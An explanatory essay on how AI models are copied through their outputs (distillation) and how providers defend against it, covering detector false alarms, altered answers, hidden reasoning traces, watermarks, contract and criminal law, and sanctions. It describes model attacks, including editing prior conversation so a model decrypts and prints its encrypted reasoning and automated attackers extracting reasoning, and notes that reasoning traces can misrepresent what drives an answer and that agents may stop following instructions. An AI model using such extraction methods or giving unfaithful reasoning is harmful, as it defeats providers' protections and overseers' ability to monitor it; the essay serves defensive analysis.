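The sellers' traffic may look ordinary because it came from ordinary use. For instance, a reseller that relays customers' requests to a model can keep both the requests and the replies. Those customers might have wanted help with their code and not known that the transcripts would later be sold. The seller could also sell the same transcripts to ten buyers, and the provider would see no difference in its logs.

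A rival that wants broad training data can buy transcripts of other people's conversations with the service. Someone cloning a loan-scoring rule needs answers near a particular threshold and is unlikely to find them in transcripts already for sale. They could pay a seller to send the right queries, but the seller's account would then show the pattern the provider is looking for.

Evidence that a company bought a provider's answers has to come from outside the query logs, such as from payment records, a seller's files or a former employee. If the logs show no suspicious queries from a company, it may still have trained on the answers, but the logs are not evidence that it did.

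### Why most flagged accounts are innocent

Even a good detector mostly flags innocent accounts if copying is rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and one in 10,000 is extracting the model. A detector catches 95% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the model | 100 | 95 |
| Innocent | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

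Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged accounts (about 0.9%) belong to copiers. A provider that banned every flagged account would lose roughly 105 innocent customers for each copier it stopped.

Even if the detector caught every copier, the share of flagged accounts that belong to copiers would rise only to 1.0%. Reducing false alarms would help far more. For copiers to make up half the flagged accounts, the detector could wrongly flag only about one innocent account in 10,500.

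A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged accounts, would leave about 90 copiers and 100 innocent customers, so 47% of the accounts still flagged would be copiers. This holds only if the two tests' errors are independent. Constant use and very high volume, for example, are not independent signs, because a busy automated service will show both.

The result also depends heavily on how common copying is. If one account in 100 were copying the model, perhaps during a large campaign, 49% of the accounts flagged by the original detector would be copiers. Providers seldom know the true proportion, because they have to estimate it from the copiers they have already caught.

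The false alarms won't fall on customers at random. Several kinds of innocent user behave very much like copiers:

- **Evaluators** test models on broad collections of difficult problems, often several times each, and hurry to test a new model on the day it comes out. A rival does much the same.
- **Auditors** may submit pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's age or sex. This looks like a search for the threshold.
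- **Researchers** send artificial or altered inputs and stop when the experiment ends, which resembles preparation for offline evasion.
- **Heavy customers** run automated work day and night, and some have several accounts.

Query volume distinguishes some of these from a rival's campaign. An evaluator who asks 5,000 questions ten times each sends 50,000 requests, far fewer than the millions that Anthropic alleges. But 50,000 queries were also enough to copy the moderation vendor's system, so a small provider can't use volume in the same way.

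A real case of the resemblance arose in early July 2026, when, according to Tom's Hardware, independent researchers tested whether they could recover encrypted reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. They gave a leading model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. The researchers then reported the flaw to the providers. OpenAI dates the start of the hostile campaign to the same week as the tests.

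## Which defences and legal remedies answer which motive

A provider often can't tell why someone is copying its model, but it still has to choose its defences. Most defences hinder one kind of copier and hardly affect another, and honest customers usually bear some of the cost:

| Defence | Hinders most | Barely affects | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels or rounded scores | Exact copying of a simple scoring rule | Avoiding fees, building a rival | They can't see which cases are borderline |
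| Query limits and account checks | Building a rival | A fee avoider with one busy account | Delays for new customers |
| Lower prices | Avoiding fees | The other three motives | None |
| Altered answers | Building a rival | Evasion with a rough copy | Worse answers for anyone wrongly suspected |
| Withheld reasoning traces | Building a rival | The other three motives | Less material for checking the model |
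| Watermarks and fingerprints | Selling or releasing a copy | Any private copy | Sometimes odd wording or a wrong label |
| Frequent retraining | Evasion, cloning a scoring rule | Avoiding fees, building a rival | Verdicts that change without warning |
| Checks outside the model | Evasion | Avoiding fees, building a rival | Delays and additional false alarms |

### Scores, limits and prices

If a moderation service returns only "acceptable" or "abusive", without a score, outsiders cannot calculate a simple model's parameters exactly, and they take longer to find the threshold. But withholding scores hardly hinders someone who wants a useful classifier, since Shafran and colleagues found that a copy trained on scores is little better than one trained on labels.

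Honest customers often need the score. A website might ask a person to review every comment that scores between 40 and 60, which it can't do with labels alone. Rounding scores to the nearest ten would preserve most of that use, though it would still give a copier more information than labels would. Sometimes the provider only has to limit who sees the score. Proofpoint's spam scores were useful to its customers, but outsiders who didn't need them could also find them in email headers.

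A query limit works only if it is lower than what a copier needs and higher than what honest customers use. The moderation vendor from the earlier example can't set such a limit, because each website it serves sends a million comments a month and a copy takes only 50,000. A limit does hinder a rival that needs millions of answers, because it must open many accounts to get them. In February, Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes copiers most often exploited. Genuine students and new companies also have to pass those checks.

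Lowering the price reduces the incentive to copy a service to avoid its fees. One of the vendor's customer websites would spend $9,000 on engineering and pay for 50,000 queries to build a surrogate that costs $0.0002 per comment to run. Over a year of 12 million comments, copying saves nothing if the API charges about $0.00095 per comment instead of $0.0011. A 13% discount would remove the motive for a website that plans only a year ahead. If the vendor gave the discount to all 200 websites, it would lose about $29,000 a month, as much as if 27 of them left. It would do better to offer the discount only to its largest customers, who have the most to gain from copying.

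The provider can also sell permission to copy. According to CNAS, some developers, including OpenAI, offer distillation tools to business customers. A customer who only wants a cheaper model can then get one openly, but a provider is unlikely to sell the same permission to a competitor or a spammer.

Anthropic has made failed copying attempts more expensive. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that since 24 September 2026 the company has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers, where it believes the filters are wrong less than 0.1% of the time. Even at that rate, a customer who sends a million innocent requests could pay for up to 1,000 that got no answer.

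### Answers that are harder to learn from

Instead of blocking a suspected copier, a provider can give it answers that make poor training data. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend this in their September advisory, which tells American AI companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers. But the provider has to suspect the right accounts, and fewer than one in 100 accounts flagged by the hypothetical detector in the previous section belonged to a copier. More than 99% of the customers given worse answers would not be copying the service.

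Another approach alters every user's answers to hamper the training of copies, in ways customers hardly notice. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that the leading methods of this kind significantly weakened both the original model and the copy, which made them impractical. The paper proposes rewriting the model's reasoning traces, which can still end in the correct answer, so a customer who reads only the answer need not lose anything.

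Copiers can look for signs of sabotage, and the agencies say some of the Chinese companies' campaigns did. Wrong answers to mathematics problems are easy to find and discard, so the sabotage has to damage something a program can't check. The damage also has to survive the copier's later reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues criticise most tests of such defences for leaving out this step.

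The provider may not know whether the alteration worked. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says researchers have often seen a teacher model's answers unexpectedly make the student model worse without any sabotage. A rival that gets a bad student might therefore blame its own methods, and the provider couldn't tell whether its defence was the cause.

Altering verdicts is a much worse idea for the moderation vendor. If it reversed 5% of the verdicts for a website it suspected of copying, that website would make 50,000 wrong decisions a month, while a scammer could still train a useful rough copy. If a loan-scoring service altered its scores, a researcher auditing it might publish a false finding of discrimination.

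Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to correct, because a customer who receives a slightly worse answer probably won't suspect anything and so won't complain, as they could about a refusal. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's June announcement that Claude Fable 5 would give less effective help with developing competing models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said its measures against distillation attempts would be visible, though.

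### Protecting reasoning traces

Providers of closed models already hid their exact reasoning traces in 2026, but encrypted copies passed through customers' software. According to an Anthropic help page, a user could edit the conversation that came before an encrypted block to get Claude to decrypt the block and print its contents.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since restricted what anyone can do with an encrypted trace. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* describes how OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models link each trace to the conversation that produced it. If someone edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that followed. Older models with weaker protection can't read the new models' traces. OpenAI also trains the models to refuse requests for their reasoning and uses classifiers to look for leaks.

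Anthropic has similar rules. According to KultureGeek, API accounts opened since 31 August can't edit some parts of the earlier conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting trace.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the results of an internal test in which automated attackers tried to extract reasoning and adapted to the model's responses. One type of attack sought reasoning from an earlier request, and ANI gives the results for a second type, which sought reasoning from the request in progress:

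| Reasoning the attacker wanted | Success against GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | Success against GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

Suppose a copier wants 800,000 worked solutions, the number DeepSeek used to train its R1 student models, and each successful attack yields one. At a success rate of 54%, the copier needs about 1.5 million attempts. At 0.2%, it needs 400 million. The second type of attack, which now works better than the first, would still take about 89 million. At four attempts per account, roughly the average in the July campaign against OpenAI, those attempts would require about 22 million accounts.

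But these rates are averages, and a copier would use the best attack available. OKdiario reports that the test combined six attacking models. If all six counted equally, one could have extracted current reasoning in 5.4% of its attempts while the other five always failed. A skilled person might also find an attack that the six models missed.

The two sets of safeguards OpenAI compared were on different models, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the safeguards alone. The figures also may not apply everywhere customers can use the models. According to Tom's Hardware, in September OpenAI still had to bring partner-hosted versions up to the same level of protection.

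Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says "early evidence" suggests that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes the company's more precise claim that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic estimated how much real copiers obtained, whereas OpenAI measured how often a test attack succeeded.

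A 90% reduction leaves copiers with ten times as many reasoning tokens as a 99% reduction. If they used to harvest a billion tokens in some period, they would now get 100 million with the first and ten million with the second. Headlines that use "up to 99%" leave out the weaker result.

Anthropic also had to decide which traffic came from distillers. If some of them switched to requests that its classifiers don't recognise, the measured amount of distillation would fall even if the real amount stayed the same. KultureGeek points out that these are the company's own measurements and don't show whether copiers have moved to other providers. Anthropic published the measurements on 12 October, six weeks after the restriction on new accounts began, so copiers had had little time to find a way around it.

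The measures were expensive for Anthropic. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of traffic. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's output price of $15 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth up to $15 million. Anthropic presumably accepted these losses because it expected to benefit from the defence, though it may have wanted to reassure officials as well as protect its models.

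These figures don't measure how much worse a rival's model becomes. If Javaheri and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning makes up for missing traces, even a perfect defence of the traces would protect less than the percentages suggest. It would not stop the website that copies its moderation service, because the website needs only the verdicts.

### What paying users lose

O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them. He is mainly concerned with agents that work with little supervision. A trace often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and someone reading it may be able to stop the agent before it destroys anything.

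O'Shei accepts that a trace isn't always reliable, because a model can write reasoning that doesn't match what determines its answer. But an imperfect warning is still useful if the customer would otherwise discover the problem only after a database has been deleted. A summary might leave out that warning, and the customer would have no way to know.

The objection applies more to the policy of hiding traces than to the defences of late 2026. OpenAI's customers were already getting summaries, so the new safeguards mostly closed unauthorised ways of seeing the full traces. The direct cost of these safeguards falls on developers whose software edits earlier messages, perhaps to shorten a long conversation. Anthropic warns on its help page that when its API drops reasoning from an edited conversation, the model may produce significantly more output tokens, which the developer pays for.

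Providers could let selected customers read exact traces under a contract that forbids training on them. That would help a hospital or a bank more than a small developer, which would have trouble proving it wasn't a front for a competitor. Providers could also monitor the traces themselves, but customers would then have to trust the company whose model may be misbehaving. O'Shei is right that this is a real loss for anyone who gives an agent the power to do damage. Whether the protection justifies that loss depends largely on how much rivals gain from traces, which is still disputed.

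### Why a watermark needs a copy to test

A watermark is a pattern that a provider puts in its answers so that a model trained on them will repeat it. For example, a language model might use "begin" more often than "start" in certain kinds of sentence. No reader would notice, but a model trained on a million replies could learn the pattern. A fingerprint uses peculiarities the provider's model already has, so the provider doesn't need to change any answers.

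The moderation vendor could make a fingerprint from 100 unusual comments on which either verdict would be reasonable. An unrelated filter that chose each verdict at random would match the vendor's model on about 50 of them. Suppose the vendor opens a trial account with a new rival, submits the comments and gets 80 matches. The random filter would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of matching at least that many.

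Real filters don't decide at random, so two companies' filters might agree on 65 of the comments without any copying if both were trained on the same public data. The vendor would have to test some filters known not to be copies before it could judge whether 80 matches suggested copying.

False matches are a serious problem in court because a real copier can claim that its own match is false. If a test wrongly implicates 1% of innocent models, a provider that tests 500 of them should expect about five false matches. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* says that most watermarking methods for APIs produce enough false alarms to let a copier plausibly deny copying.

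If a company buys transcripts from a reseller and trains a model on them, the model may learn the provider's watermark. Testing for the watermark would then suggest where the training data came from, which query logs can't show because the company never contacted the provider. The test wouldn't show who collected the data or whether the buyer knew its source.

Now suppose the copier is the scammer who tests comments on a private surrogate. The surrogate may contain the same watermark as the rival's product, but the vendor can't send its 100 test comments to the surrogate because the scammer doesn't sell it or let anyone else query it. The vendor sees only the finished scams, which contain no watermark because the scammer wrote them.

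The watermark doesn't make rehearsal less useful, either. The surrogate still predicts which comments are likely to get through, even if it gives a few odd verdicts on other inputs. A website with a private copy is in nearly the same position as the scammer, except that the vendor knows its name and could ask a court to order an inspection. But the vendor would first need a reason to suspect the website, which the watermark can't provide.

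A provider worried about rivals has good reason to prepare a fingerprint, especially since it has no downside for honest customers, but one worried about evasion should spend the money on something else.

### Retraining and checks outside the model

Retraining changes the model that an attacker has practised on, so it helps most against evasion and against people who have learned a scoring rule. In the earlier example, a spammer with a $9,000 surrogate gets 380 more messages through per 1,000, each worth one cent, which comes to $3,800 a month if the spammer sends a million messages a month. If the provider retrains its filter after a month and the surrogate becomes worthless, the spammer has lost $5,200 and will build another only if it costs less than $3,800. It may, because the spammer can reuse the software from the first attempt.

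Retraining usually reduces a spammer's earnings without ending them, because the spammer's surrogate seldom becomes useless. Retraining doesn't hurt a rival or a fee avoider, whose copy keeps giving the old answers, which may be good enough for sorting messages.

Changing the model also affects honest customers. A bank that approved every applicant above 600 may find that the new model gives the same people different scores, and it then has to retest its threshold before relying on the service. Applicants may wonder why their scores fell when their finances hadn't changed.

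Checks outside the model help because the surrogate doesn't imitate them. A website might hold the first comments from every new account for an hour, or limit how many links an account can post. The scammer can't test these rules by querying the moderation vendor, because the vendor doesn't apply them. A scammer who evades the model 40% of the time will still fail if the account looks suspicious for other reasons.

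But every extra check can make its own mistakes. If the model wrongly removes 1% of honest comments and a second check wrongly removes another 1%, together they may remove almost 2%. Rules about account age hurt new users most. These checks also don't make copying any harder, and they may help a rival if they lead the provider to spend less on protecting the model itself.

### Contracts, trade secrets and copyright

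Contract terms are the most direct legal remedy against a rival. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the Frontier Model Forum says that adversarial distillation often breaches a developer's terms of use or licence. A ban on competing models is less suited to fee avoidance. A company that copies a language model to sort its own messages doesn't obviously compete with the provider, so a provider that objects needs a broader rule against training on the model's answers.

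The remedy may also be worth very little. If a website stops paying $1,100 a month, the damages won't cover the cost of a lawsuit, and closing its account doesn't punish it once the copy is finished. Damages against a successful rival could be much larger, but the provider would have to prove that the copied answers won the rival its customers.

Contracts normally bind only the people who agree to them. A company that buys transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted the provider's terms. The same is true of someone who sends email to a company with a spam filter, or who learns about a bank's scoring rule by applying for loans.

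Trade-secret law doesn't depend on a contract. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. A website operator who studies a service through their own account therefore has a better defence than a rival that opens thousands of accounts under false names. Just Security calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs are trade secrets at all, since the provider shows each one to a customer.

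The appeals court ruling in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) is somewhat encouraging for providers. The defendants had used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that each quote being public didn't settle whether taking so many was improper. A quote resembles the output of a scoring service, but the secret in that case was a database of insurance rates, and a court might treat a trained model differently.

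Copyright is probably the weakest remedy. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a US appeals court held that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright, so a reply that a model wrote on its own may not qualify. A provider would have a stronger claim if a rival copied text that its employees had written. In February 2025, a federal court in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' editorial summaries of legal cases to train a competing search tool. Ross appealed. A rival that trains on Claude's answers isn't obviously copying anything comparable to those summaries.

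### False accounts and computer misuse

Criminal liability depends less on the copier's motive than on how the copier got access. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids using a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with access to information doesn't break this law merely by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. A customer that pays for an AI service and trains a copy on the answers it receives is therefore unlikely to have committed this crime, even if it has broken its contract.

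The legal case against copiers is stronger when they use false accounts. Just Security suggests that unauthorised-access charges may fit distillation campaigns better than trade-secret charges, because the companies behind them used fraudulent credentials to get around restrictions. Fraud law might also apply. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that lying to obtain a contract can be fraud even if the liar didn't intend to cause the victim a financial loss, so paying for every query isn't necessarily a defence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the copier was trying to obtain money or property, and a court might not regard a model's answers as either.

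Extracting hidden reasoning is harder to classify. OpenAI said that the operators in July manipulated the model until it reproduced the reasoning, and did not break the company's encryption or get into a database. A court would have to decide whether that counts as entering an off-limits part of the computer or only as asking a question the provider would have preferred the model not to answer.

None of this matters much for the scammer, because defrauding people is already a crime and the scams are far easier to prove than the existence of a private surrogate model.

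### Government action and enforcement abroad

In 2026 the US government began to treat distillation as a national security issue. The White House issued a memorandum on it in April (Sokhansanj, 2026, *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*). The agencies' advisory followed in September. It recommends precautions to American companies but imposes no penalties.

Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, proposed in May 2025 that Congress make it a crime to intentionally distil a model in breach of the provider's terms. Such a law would apply regardless of motive. A website that copied a $1,100-a-month service could commit the same offence as a company that collected millions of answers for a rival model, and so could an auditor if the terms forbade copying.

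Just Security expects legislation to take time and proposes that the president use existing powers in three steps. The first would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. The second would be an executive order that stops American cloud companies from supplying the three companies with computing power for training, and freezes the assets of individuals who ran the campaigns. If the campaigns continued, the third would impose full sanctions on the companies themselves.

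Putting a company on the Entity List may not stop it from collecting large amounts of data from American models. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet NSA, CISA and FBI say that by mid-2026 the company had distilled billions of tokens of data from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The listing wasn't a response to distillation, so it doesn't show how Zhipu would react to a penalty for copying. Just Security also notes that listed Chinese companies have created new subsidiaries within weeks, and that Washington had suspended a rule against this practice until November 2026.

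Prosecution is difficult because American courts can't easily try people who stay in China. A civil judgment would be hard to collect for the same reason. Sanctions don't require an arrest, and they can affect banks and cloud companies outside China that want to keep doing business with the United States. However, China could retaliate. Its control over critical minerals is the most serious threat, according to Just Security.

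Sokhansanj argues that before imposing new restrictions, policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes to the threat. That seems right, because sanctions would also hurt businesses that use Chinese models and had no part in the copying. If distillation saves a company only a few weeks, that harm is too great for such a short delay.

Even severe sanctions can't withdraw a model from people who have already downloaded it. According to the Tribune, Anthropic claims that Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to develop GLM-5.3. Anyone who already has the GLM-5.3 files can keep running them without dealing with Zhipu again.
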